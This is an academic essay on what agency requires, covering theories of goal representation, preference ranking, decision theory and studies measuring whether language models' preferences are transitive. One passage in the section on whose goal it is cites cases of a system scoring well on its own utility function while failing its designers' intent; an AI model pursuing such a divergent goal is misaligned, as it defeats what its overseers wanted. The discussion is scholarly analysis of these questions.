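Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome in a way that is "decouplable" from any particular behaviour. This means the same state must be able to bring about the outcome by different means.

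"Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep people balanced while they throw a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they contribute to many other actions in the same way. The outcome can be as narrow as grasping a cup or as broad as buying a train ticket. The state only has to be *able* to work by different means. A premotor state that has always produced the same grasp still counts if it would produce a different grasp after the loss of a finger.

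By this criterion, the heart and the motor neuron do not represent anything. The heart can circulate nutrients only by contracting and moving blood, and the neuron can make the muscle contract only by firing and releasing a neurotransmitter. The desire for water easily meets the criterion.

### Comparison with Price

The philosopher Carolyn Price offered an earlier account in 2001, which Ward reads in two ways. On the simpler reading, a system represents goals if its movements serve different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shield their eyes, so to explain why someone did it we have to mention their goal at the time. The heart's movements always serve the same function, so we can explain them without mentioning a goal. Ward objects that this reading makes the system's internal workings irrelevant. A bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like tail that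 propels it, may take it towards food on one occasion and away from danger on another, even if the machinery inside is very simple.

On the other reading, Price also requires that different internal states prompt the same movement when it serves different functions. Ward requires the converse, that a single state can prompt different movements. Both accounts count the honeybee's dance, which directs other bees to nectar, as representing a goal. Price counts it because several dances can lead to the same flight movement, which takes the bee to different places depending on the wind, while Ward counts it because one dance leads bees to one place by whatever movements the wind makes necessary.

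Price and Ward disagree about an animal with a navigation system whose only function is to take it back to its birthplace to mate. Price thinks the system doesn't need to represent a goal, because its function never varies. Ward thinks it could represent one, for instance if the same internal state makes the animal swim in water and fly in air. Ward's view is more plausible. An animal with only one goal has nothing to rank, but that is no reason to deny that it represents that goal.

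### Objections to Ward

The most serious objection to Ward's account is about how to count behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a motor neuron releases neurotransmitter at many separate junctions with the muscle. If each rate or each junction counts as a different behaviour, the heart and the neuron both have several ways of achieving their outcomes, and the states Ward calls triggers would count as representations. She replies that accounts of perception face the same problem, because a slightly different viewing distance could count as a different stimulus, and she sketches two solutions.

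One option is to let the purpose of the explanation decide what counts as the same behaviour. Physiologists rarely care which junction released the neurotransmitter, so they would count a release at any junction as the same behaviour. Ward admits that a state would then be a representation only relative to a context. This would be a serious problem for a realist who accepts the four requirements, because whether something is an agent could depend on who is explaining it and why.

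Ward's other suggestion is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the representation treats them as different. This draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, which distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a directive representation guides the consumer's action, and the consumer's function is to make the world match the representation. Ward concedes that her suggestion may be circular, or may only replace the problem of counting behaviours with the problem of counting functions.

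Another objection comes from work on signalling games, in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. Several philosophers hold that a signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, which suggests that a tight link with behaviour makes a state directive. Ward answers that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. A tight link is not enough to make something a representation, since the heart's beating is tightly linked to the flow of blood but does not represent a command to the blood.

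Ward also accepts that, by her criterion, the brain would not represent many of the motor commands and goals that neuroscientists say it does. She regards this as a strength, since scientists are often unsure when to use the word "represent".

Another difficulty is that some desires cannot bring about their outcomes. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, mentions the desire that it rain tomorrow and the desire to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. Taken literally, Ward's criterion implies that these desires represent nothing, because they cannot contribute to what they are desires for. Millikan avoids this by saying that a representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it towards making it satisfied. That function depends on which past effects of such mechanisms explain why they survived. A desire can have this function and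 never fulfil it, as many sperm never fertilise an egg. Ward notes that one could restate her criterion in terms of functions. That version looks better, since a goal must be able to go unfulfilled.

### The thermostat step by step

The Watt governor regulates the speed of a steam engine with spinning arms that adjust the engine's throttle valve. Ward argues that the angle of the arms does not represent how far the valve should open, because the arms can move the valve only through a fixed linkage. She does not discuss thermostats, but similar reasoning applies to a simple one that switches a boiler on when the room is below the set point and off when it is above.

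1. **Identify the directive state.** This is the set point. The thermometer reading is a descriptive state.
2. **Identify the outcome.** The obvious candidate is a room at 20°C.
3. **Check that the contribution is specific.** Turning the dial from 20 to 21 makes the room settle about one degree warmer, so it is.
4. **Look for different behaviours that could bring about the outcome.** In a cold room the thermostat can only close a switch. If the boiler has broken down, it goes on closing the switch, even if there is a working electric heater in the corner.

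This suggests that the set point is a trigger. But the thermostat also opens the switch when the room is too warm, which likewise brings the room closer to 20°C. If opening and closing the switch are two behaviours, the set point passes the test. Ward avoids the same problem with the governor by treating the valve's position as the outcome. If she had chosen a steady engine speed instead, the governor could have achieved it in two ways, by opening the valve and by closing it.

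Ward cannot easily exclude the thermostat by arguing that it never has a choice of means, since only one switch position helps in any given condition. Her homing animal also has one suitable behaviour for water and another for air. To exclude the thermostat, she needs a principled way of counting behaviours, which she also needs to answer the objection about heart rates.

A controller that could also open windows, lower blinds or turn on a second heater would clearly pass the test. Passing does not make it an agent, since it may have no other goals to rank, but it suggests that representing a goal takes less than one might expect. The maintenance robot passes if a stored description of a working machine can lead it to replace a belt or tighten a bolt, depending on the fault, but not if it only runs one fixed sequence triggered by a light.

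### States that both describe and direct

Millikan argues that some representations are both descriptive and directive, and names them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call signals both that there is food and that they should come. The call probably causes a chick to move directly, without first producing a belief that there is food nearby, which the chick then combines with a desire to eat. Millikan interprets the bee dance similarly, and thinks human intentions may work this way too, since an intention to travel on Friday both directs what someone does and describes a future around which they can plan.

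She considers these states more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a belief about where food is, or a desire to eat, only by combining the two, which requires some capacity for practical inference. A chick can respond to the call without this capacity.

If Millikan is right, a single state could meet part of the requirement to represent goals and part of the requirement to represent the environment. The four requirements allow this, because they specify what an agent has to represent but not how many states it should use. By Ward's standard, the hen's food call represents a goal if it leads the chicks to walk round a bucket or squeeze under a fence to reach the food. If it makes them run straight ahead whatever is in the way, it works only as a trigger.

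### Whose goal is it?

A thermostat's owner chooses the temperature, so even if the set point represents a goal, one may doubt that it is the thermostat's goal. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a system acts only if its behaviour depends on what it has learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarises his conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
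2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

For example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets then comes to cause pecking, and the bird's own history explains this connection. A thermostat's internal state also correlates with the temperature and causes the heating to come on, but engineers made that connection.

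Daniel Dennett, who holds that goals depend on patterns of behaviour, objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same connections as learning. Butlin concedes that it is unsatisfying to reply that plants and thermostats would be agents if learning were not required. He suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, but says a full defence would need more, and accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument.

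But Butlin thinks learning is not enough, because a system can learn to perform a function without gaining a goal. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label images by comparing its answers with the correct ones. It meets Dretske's conditions and has the function of classifying images, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything, just as the heart has a function but no goal.

Butlin argues that a system has a goal only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect the situations it faces later. The feedback includes both a measure of success and the next situation, and the system uses this to favour outputs that lead to more success over a whole period of interaction. An example would be a bird that learned to lift a lid because there was food underneath. Lifting the lid brings no immediate benefit, and we explain the behaviour by what it leads to. Butlin attributes the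 goal to the whole system because the whole system interacts with its surroundings, and he counts reinforcement learners as agents on this basis.

It seems to follow that a goal can belong to a system even if someone else supplied the standard of success. Programmers choose what to reward, much as natural selection shaped what birds find tasty, and in both cases the learner's own interactions explain why it does one thing and not another. A system's goal can also differ from what its designers wanted. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) represents the designers' intention and the system's utility function as two separate functions, and describes cases in which a system scores highly on its own function while doing badly by the designers' standard. Such a system would be hard to describe if the designers' goal were the only one involved.

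A drawback of Butlin's account is that it implies two systems can behave identically even if only one has a goal. Engineers could train a system to copy a reinforcement learner by giving it the correct response to each situation. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own learning never took account of the consequences of its outputs. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first. Many people will find this hard to believe, because the replica would look for water when thirsty and would try as many ways of getting it as anyone else.

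Having a goal in Butlin's sense also differs from representing one. He says his account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A bird may have learned to lift the lid without having any state that stands for the food. Conversely, the maintenance robot may represent a goal it never learned if a user gives it a description of a working machine. An employee who follows a manager's instructions likewise gets a goal from someone else, and is still acting. So anyone who thinks agents must acquire their goals by learning is proposing a fifth requirement.

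### The enactivist challenge

Enactivists understand cognition as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, and many deny that directed action needs a representation of its target. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024) says that radical enactivism supports the idea that we can understand basic perception and action without representational content. According to a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object in the book even to theories that posit only minimal representations closely tied to action. In *The primacy of skilled intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) propose that an individual can be directed at something without mental content by being selectively open and responsive to what its surroundings allow it to do.

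Dreyfus gives the best-known examples in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, though he is interpreting Merleau-Ponty and does not call himself an enactivist there. An expert tennis player absorbed in a game does not think about the angle of the racket and could not say what it was. The player feels the situation drawing the arm into position, and moves to reduce a sense that something is out of balance. Dreyfus and his brother also had Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although he had no time to make plans. Dreyfus compares such skills to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of soap responds to local forces, without the spherical shape playing any part in causing the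 result.

Air Force psychologists tracked the eye movements of instructor pilots during simulated flight. The instructors taught beginners a rule for the order in which to scan the instruments, and thought they followed it themselves, but their eye movements varied with the situation and did not seem to follow any rule. They could not have been aiming at a pattern they didn't know they had.

Webber (2002) replies in *Doing without representation* that these cases rule out only conceptual representation. A conceptual representation has parts that connect it to other thoughts, so someone who has it can draw conclusions from it and usually put it into words. Webber argues that a brain state could specify an outcome to aim for without being available for reasoning. For example, people in a lift shuffle until they are a comfortable distance apart. The distance varies between cultures, and nobody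 in the lift can say what it is, but their brains may still specify it. Similarly, Garcia describes an artificial agent that can use part of its utility function to score possible states but cannot examine that part.

Dreyfus also points out that a shot can feel right even if it fails to clear the net, and that it can feel more or less right, whereas the intention to clear the net either succeeds or fails. Webber answers that the brain may represent the movement as well as its result, and that a movement can match an ideal more or less closely. Dreyfus bases another argument on Schneider, a brain-damaged former soldier who could grasp his nose when asked to but could not point to it. Dreyfus argues that if Schneider had represented where his nose was, he could have done both. Webber thinks this follows only if the representation was conceptual, and so available for other tasks.

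Webber's reply shows only that skilled action may involve representation. To show that it does, we need evidence about what causes the movements. *Motor representation in goal ascription* holds that accurate control of actions on objects requires motor representations of outcomes, such as grasping a box, and not just of how the joints should move. Ward's premotor example also supports this. A radical enactivist could question whether these states have content, but would then need another explanation of how one state leads to so many different grasps. The soap bubble example does not provide one, because no state inside the bubble has that role.

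Dreyfus's examples also mostly concern the means to a goal. The pilots had no scanning pattern in mind, but presumably they wanted to keep track of the aircraft, and Kaplan presumably wanted to win. The thesis requires agents to represent goals, but not every movement they make. A counterexample would be a creature that acts only by skilled response and never represents a goal. Dreyfus does not describe one, although simple animals might qualify.

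### Do goals and descriptions arise together?

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) challenge the requirements on different grounds. They accept that agents have representations but doubt that an agent first describes the world and then evaluates it. They think both the description and the evaluation come from the agent's goal. They take this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we class different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose, not because they are alike in themselves.

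In the theory of Amir and colleagues, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, such as the turns a rat takes in a maze and what it finds after each. The agent's policy and its environment together determine a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is an ordering of such distributions, where A ≽ B means that distribution A is at least as good as distribution B for that goal. If B ≽ A also holds, the agent can ignore the difference between them. The ordering therefore groups the distributions into classes of equally good ones, which Amir and colleagues call telic states.

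They illustrate this with someone who is planning a walk to the park and knows six routes. If the person only wants to get there, the differences between the routes don't matter. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the person needs to represent which routes pass a favourite café and which don't.

Amir and colleagues describe the theory as a middle ground between representational views and the enactivist rejection of representation. If the theory is correct, the four requirements do not correspond to four separate parts of an agent. The theory's definition of a goal also includes the ranking of outcomes.

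Under this theory, the agent still has to represent its environment. To sort the routes by whether they pass the café, the person has to know where the café is, and wanting coffee does not provide that information. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and leave aside how it acquires one. The agent groups its possible experiences according to its goal, but how likely they are depends on the model.

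The theory's definition of equivalence also has a technical problem. Since two distributions are rarely equally good, Amir and colleagues allow an agent to treat them as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a small amount. Suppose that amount is 0.05, and three plans have chances of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 of passing the café. The plan with 0.86 is equivalent to each of the others, but those two are not equivalent to each other, so the plans do not fall into separate classes. The theory would need another way to draw the boundaries between classes.

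The evidence from neuroscience is suggestive but inconclusive. Amir and colleagues cite findings that maps in the hippocampus, a brain area important for navigation and memory, change with an animal's goals, and that some prefrontal areas carry both value and map-like information. They also predict that the brain will represent the motivational side of two sequences of experience differently only if the animal prefers one to the other, though they call their predictions speculative. Even if the same neurons carry both kinds of information, the two could still vary independently. For example, a rat that has just drunk its fill may still know the path to water even though it no longer prefers that path.

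## Ranking goals and choosing among them

A system can represent several goals and achieve none of them, because they compete for the same time and body. To finish either of its two jobs, the maintenance robot needs a way to decide which comes first, and it has to stick to that decision long enough to complete the job.

The robot could choose among its goals without ranking them. It could work through them in the order in which it received them, or its builders could add a rule that a fire alarm interrupts everything else. These methods become awkward as the number of goals grows. Ten goals form 45 pairs, and if the builders write a separate rule for each pair, the rules may form a cycle, with repairs taking priority over cleaning, cleaning over recharging, and recharging over repairs. A single ordering of the ten goals determines which goal in each pair takes priority and cannot contain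 a cycle.

A system with only one goal has no such conflicts. An animal whose only goal is to return to its birthplace may have to choose between two routes, but it can take the one more likely to get it there, which requires ranking actions but not goals. Some single goals do involve ranking outcomes. If the goal is a room as close as possible to 20°C, then 19°C is better than 17°C. But an all-or-nothing goal, such as reaching home, only sorts outcomes into successes and failures. It would be arbitrary to say that an animal that steers round obstacles on its way home becomes an agent only when it acquires a second goal. A more plausible requirement is that an agent with several goals must have some way of ranking them.

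### Completeness and transitivity

Decision theorists usually expect a ranking to meet two conditions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences coherent if they meet both.

- Completeness: for any two outcomes x and y, the system prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the system prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Strictly, the same must hold for "at least as good as", so that indifference carries over too.

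If a system's preferences over a finite set of outcomes meet both conditions, we can give each outcome x a number U(x) so that U(x) is greater than U(y) exactly when the system prefers x to y. Only the order of these numbers matters, so for three outcomes, 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that a system with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a dealer offers it three trades.

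| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 3 |

The system now has A again and is 3 units poorer, although it preferred what it received in every trade. The dealer can then repeat the three trades. A system with transitive preferences that preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, so it would refuse the first trade.

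The argument assumes that a dealer offers the trades, that the system's preferences stay the same, and that it considers each trade by itself. A system that foresaw the third trade might keep A and pay nothing. Philosophers have designed money pumps that work on some systems with foresight, but these need further assumptions about how the system plans.

Economists have a related test for choices made at varying prices. Suppose a shopper buys two loaves when a loaf costs £2 and a bottle of milk £1, but buys two bottles of milk when the prices are reversed. Each time, the shopper spends £4 when two of the other item would have cost £2. No utility function that increases with money can explain both purchases. An adversary who bought each pair for £2 and sold it to the shopper for £4 would make £4 in total. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this kind of test to AI models, using indices of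 how much an adversary could in principle extract from a model's choices. The indices are positive exactly when the choices are inconsistent with maximising utility.

### Risky choices and utility

Even a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes gives a system little help when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Suppose the maintenance robot ranks a working machine first, an informed engineer second, and a broken machine that nobody knows about third. It is certain to find the engineer if it looks for her, but the repair has only a 0.6 chance of success, and a failed repair would leave it with the worst outcome. Two assignments of numbers fit its ranking:

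- With values of 10, 7 and 0, the repair is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 7, so the robot should look for the engineer.
- With values of 10, 4 and 0, the repair is still worth 6, which is more than 4, so the robot should attempt it.

The ranking is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which choice is right. The robot could adopt a rule that uses only the ranking, such as always choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. But it would then refuse to attempt a repair with a 99.9% chance of success.

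The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive suitable numbers from preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the four axioms of their theory. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, implies that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The fourth, independence, states that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change the preference between them.

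Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u such that the system prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius scale. The sizes of differences in utility can therefore be compared, which a ranking alone doesn't allow.

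The proof also suggests how to measure utility. We assign the robot's best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst 0. We then offer the robot a choice between the informed engineer for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst, and vary p until the robot is indifferent. The gamble has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the informed engineer also has utility p. In the two cases above, p would be 0.7 and 0.4.

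This procedure takes the probabilities as given. But someone may bet on rain because they think rain is likely or because they badly want the prize, and a single choice does not reveal which. Davidson (2001) explains in *Essays on Actions and Events* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926. Imagine that someone is offered two bets. One gives them $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, and the other swaps these outcomes. If they don't care which bet they get, they must think rain is as likely as not. One can then use bets on rain to measure how much they value various prizes, and use those values to measure how likely they think other events are.

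The theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its axioms, and a system might violate them and still act, so the theorem does not show that agents must have utility functions. It also does not show that a system satisfying the axioms calculates with utilities internally. The same question arises for Leonard Savage's later theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

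### Davidson on length and preference

Donald Davidson argued for a closer connection between having preferences and having consistent ones. He compared preference with length. "Longer than" is transitive, and if it weren't, we couldn't rank objects by length, let alone measure them. Suppose we compare rods by laying them side by side, two at a time, and find that a is longer than b, b than c, and c than a. We might decide that the test was faulty or that the rods had changed shape. We could also give up transitivity, but then it would be unclear what we meant by "length". Davidson concluded that the laws of measurement partly constitute the idea of a system of rigid objects.

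If someone seems to prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, we can suppose that they misheard a question or changed their mind. Davidson doubted that we could clearly say what would convince us that they had all three preferences at the same time. He thought we can make sense of a preference only against a background of mostly coherent attitudes, so we have to find a large degree of consistency in anyone we interpret as having preferences.

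Davidson had tested theories of choice in the laboratory before he reached this view. In an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith, people chose between every pair in a small set of alternatives, then repeated these choices in later sessions. The alternatives were complex enough that participants did not notice the repetition, and they received their winnings only at the end. At first their choices contained cycles, but these gradually disappeared, and by the sixth session everyone was almost perfectly consistent. When Davidson combined all the sessions, including the early ones, and took each person's real preference in a pair to be the option they had chosen more often, there were almost no cycles. He inferred that people had consistent values from the start and became better at choosing in line with them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

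These results fit Davidson's view, but others are harder to reconcile with it. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles in which a slightly larger prize went with a slightly smaller chance of winning. The first gamble offered $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, and the last offered $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. Some participants, whom Tversky had selected because they seemed prone to such patterns, tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were next to each other in the series and the better chance when they were far apart. These preferences form a cycle, and the obvious explanation is that the participants ignored small differences in probability but not large ones. We have no similar explanation of how the lengths of three rigid rods could form a cycle, so we have more reason to believe in cyclic preferences than in cyclic lengths.

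One can always explain such a cycle away by supposing that the participants' preferences changed between choices, or that a gamble counts as a different option when it is paired with a different alternative, a possibility Davidson raises. But if we may use these explanations whenever we like, no choices could conflict with transitivity, and we would learn nothing about someone by finding that their preferences are transitive.

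Davidson discusses a similar problem for independence. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that nearly everyone preferred $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000, but preferred a 1 in 10 chance of $1,000 to a 1 in 5 chance of $400. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that u(400) is greater than ½u(1,000). The second implies that u(1,000)/10 is greater than u(400)/5, so ½u(1,000) is greater than u(400), which contradicts the first. Tversky noted that redescribing an outcome could remove the conflict, since winning nothing after turning down a certain $400 may be worse than just winning nothing. Without limits on such redescription, he wrote, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms".

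*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) makes the claim about transitivity testable by using a model in which a chooser has several transitive orderings and draws one for each choice. For example, someone who used the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although none of the orderings is cyclic. Any transitive ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. The three probabilities therefore cannot add up to more than 2, provided that the pair on offer does not affect which ordering the chooser draws. If someone made each of the three choices 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, which no such mixture of orderings could produce.

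So we can say fairly clearly what would count as evidence of cyclic preferences, which weakens Davidson's argument that we could never find any. His more moderate claim survives, because if someone's choices formed cycles everywhere, among foods, friends and jobs, we would have no reason to attribute one preference to them rather than its opposite. Transitivity is then constitutive of preference on the whole, though people can violate it in particular cases. This supports a weak version of the second requirement, that an agent's preferences must mostly fit some ranking. But like Mises's scale of values, that ranking might be only an observer's summary of what the agent does.

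### Costly or impossible

The money pump and Davidson's argument both support transitivity, but they lead to different conclusions. The money pump assumes that a system can have cyclic preferences, since otherwise a dealer would have none to exploit, and it shows at most that having them is unwise. Someone who pays 3 units to get back what they started with is foolish, but still an agent. The money pump might also lead us to expect that evolution, competition or engineers will eliminate systems that are easy to exploit, but that is a prediction about which agents will be common.

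Davidson's argument is about what it takes to have preferences at all, so if it is sound, it is the kind of argument a constitutive thesis needs. Davidson also accepts that a person with irrational preferences can be offered bets they are sure to lose. Both claims can be true if an agent can have isolated cycles, and lose money because of them, but cannot have thoroughly cyclic preferences. Anyone who uses the money pump to show that all agents have transitive preferences is confusing the claim that cyclic preferences lose money with the claim that agents cannot have them.

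In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that, contrary to what expected utility theory suggests, rational agents need not have preferences that fit a single utility function. They also argue that an AI system's preferences could be coherent only locally. Part of their case is that completeness is much harder to defend than transitivity.

### Options that cannot be compared

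Someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist may think that neither would be better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better than the musical one. But the person may well think that the higher salary would clearly improve the legal career without making it better than music. It seems to follow that the two careers were never equally good. Some philosophers conclude that they are incomparable. Ruth Chang instead thinks that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On either view, preferences that matched how good the careers are would not be complete.

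A defender of completeness can reply that one career is better for this person, who just doesn't know which. That is sometimes true, but people can also know all the relevant facts about two options and still find no answer. If neither their feelings nor their choices favour one option, it is hard to see what would make it true that they prefer one.

A single number for each career cannot represent this situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several alternatives, including utilities that are lists of numbers. Suppose the legal career scores 8 for income and 2 for music, and the musical career scores 3 and 9. If the person prefers an option only when it is at least as good in both respects and better in one, they prefer neither career to the other. Raising the legal career's income score to 8.5 improves that career, but the person still does not prefer it to the musical one.

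A person with such gaps can still reject any option that is worse than another available one, and then pick any of those that remain. They would never accept the original legal job if the better-paid one was on offer. If they pick music, they can plan how to become a clarinettist as effectively as someone who ranked music first.

They do face a different kind of pump. Someone who has the better-paid legal job might swap it for the musical one, since they don't think the musical job is worse, and then swap that for the legal job at its original, lower pay for the same reason. They would end up worse off by their own standards than when they started. They can avoid this without a complete ranking if they remember which options they have given up and never accept one that is worse than any of those.

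We can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two identical tins of soup will take whichever is a penny cheaper, but a penny won't settle the choice between law and music for someone who cannot rank them. People with such gaps still plan, compare and choose, so a complete ranking does not seem to be necessary for agency. An agent does need to be able to compare some of its goals, because a system with several conflicting goals and no preference between any of them would have no basis for choosing.

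### Shea's unity of purpose

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realist theories have overlooked the need for coherence. Instrumentalists look at patterns of behaviour and get some coherence automatically, because a system that constantly undid its own work would not show the right pattern. Realists look at internal states, which does not ensure coherence. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, say that realists tend to treat whether a system has one representation as largely independent of whether it has another. A realist could therefore find that a system represents two goals even though its pursuit of each defeats the other.

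Shea proposes adding mechanisms for coherence to realist accounts of agency, such as whatever lets a person weigh food against social status in a fairly stable way. Without such mechanisms, a system might achieve none of its goals, however well it could calculate the best means to each. Shea also thinks that systems need these mechanisms more as their ways of choosing and controlling behaviour become more complex, because one action can then undermine another in more ways.

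Davidson and Shea both connect agency with coherence, but Davidson treats coherence as a condition on interpreting someone as having preferences at all. Shea allows that a system can have representations that do not cohere, so its design or training has to produce coherence.

Shea's mechanisms need not rank goals at all. The robot might suppress its other goals until it has finished a repair, or it might divide its day between repairs and cleaning. Either approach would prevent it from undermining itself. Shea does not require complete coherence either, since he accepts that substantial incoherence is normal in people. He treats more sophisticated coherence mechanisms as making a system more of an agent. This makes his view more plausible than an all-or-nothing requirement, but less useful for ruling out systems as agents.

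Some systems might not need such a mechanism. If a creature fed only by day and looked for mates only by night, its circumstances would keep these two goals from conflicting, and it would behave coherently. But if those circumstances changed, it could start to undermine itself and would have no means of stopping. Shea's argument gives us a reason to regard it as less of an agent than a creature that could adapt, but not to deny that it is an agent.

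### A logic of ranked outcomes

Computer scientists who design software agents have worked out how a partial ranking can control what a system tries to do. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, start with lists of acceptable outcomes, ordered from best to worst. In their example, Alice is deciding how to spend Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, and then to watch a film at home. They write this as a rule:

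saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

The symbol ⊙ means that if one outcome is not possible, the next one replaces it. Governatori and colleagues define several attitudes using rules that contain this symbol, whereas other designers treat desires and intentions as independent.

1. Alice's desires are her acceptable outcomes, even if some of them conflict.
2. Her goal is the best outcome on the list that survives any conflict with other rules.
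3. Her intention is the best outcome that she does not believe to be impossible. If John is away, she intends to visit her parents, although visiting John is still her goal.
4. Her social intention is the best outcome that is also permitted. If John is at home but the law forbids visitors, she again settles for her parents.

Conflicts arise when two rules apply at once. Suppose John is ill, and Alice has a second rule that she should not visit him when he is ill, or should at least keep the visit short. If she hasn't seen him for a long time, she may give the first rule priority. She then rejects her first choice under the second rule, which is not to visit, and her goals are to visit John and to keep the visit short. If she gives neither rule priority, both visiting and not visiting remain acceptable, but neither rule produces a goal. The logic makes precise the problem of the robot that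 has two goals and no way to choose between them.

Alice does not need to rank everything she could do. Each list covers only the options that arise in one situation, and priorities between rules matter only when the rules conflict. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to work out her attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. But unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the lists do not measure how far apart the options are in her preferences. If there is a 30% chance that John is out, the list cannot determine whether Alice should risk a wasted journey or go straight to her parents.

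### How consistent language models' preferences are

Large language models have no explicit list like Alice's, so researchers estimate their preferences from their choices. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and required them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers to reduce the influence of position. They sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. If a model chose at random, a quarter of these sets would be cyclic, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

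This is good evidence that the largest models' stated preferences are mostly transitive, but weaker evidence that they are complete. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness partly by how decisively a model chose, but the models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for calling the two outcomes incomparable.

A model's preferences about imaginary outcomes may also have little to do with what it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models from ten providers work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and answered the one it chose from each pair. In another, it saw 720 pairs of professional tasks and began the one it chose from each pair, but the experimenters cut off the work after 300 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) without warning the model. The models had clear preferences. For example,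 they favoured explaining concepts over making ethical judgements, and professional and technical work over work in real estate.

On the questions, more capable models produced cycles less often (a correlation of −0.67). But some models tended to choose whichever option came first or second, which can produce cycles by itself. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60. For the professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance.

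Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if we want to know how a model behaves, but the cause matters if we want to know whether it ranks its options. A model could rank two tasks and still have a habit of picking whichever it sees first.

Other measures give less impressive results. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models' judgements of how much a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels. If the person would pay £200 for one hotel room and £150 for another, they should be willing to pay £50 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers persistently departed from this pattern by large amounts. These are judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they do not show that the models' own preferences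 are inconsistent.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compared fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. It measured the guaranteed amount a model would accept in place of a gamble, and whether that amount stayed the same when irrelevant details changed. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones, but stability generally fell from one generation to the next. More capable models are therefore not more consistent on every measure, and stability fell in choices involving risk, which are the ones for which an agent needs a utility function.

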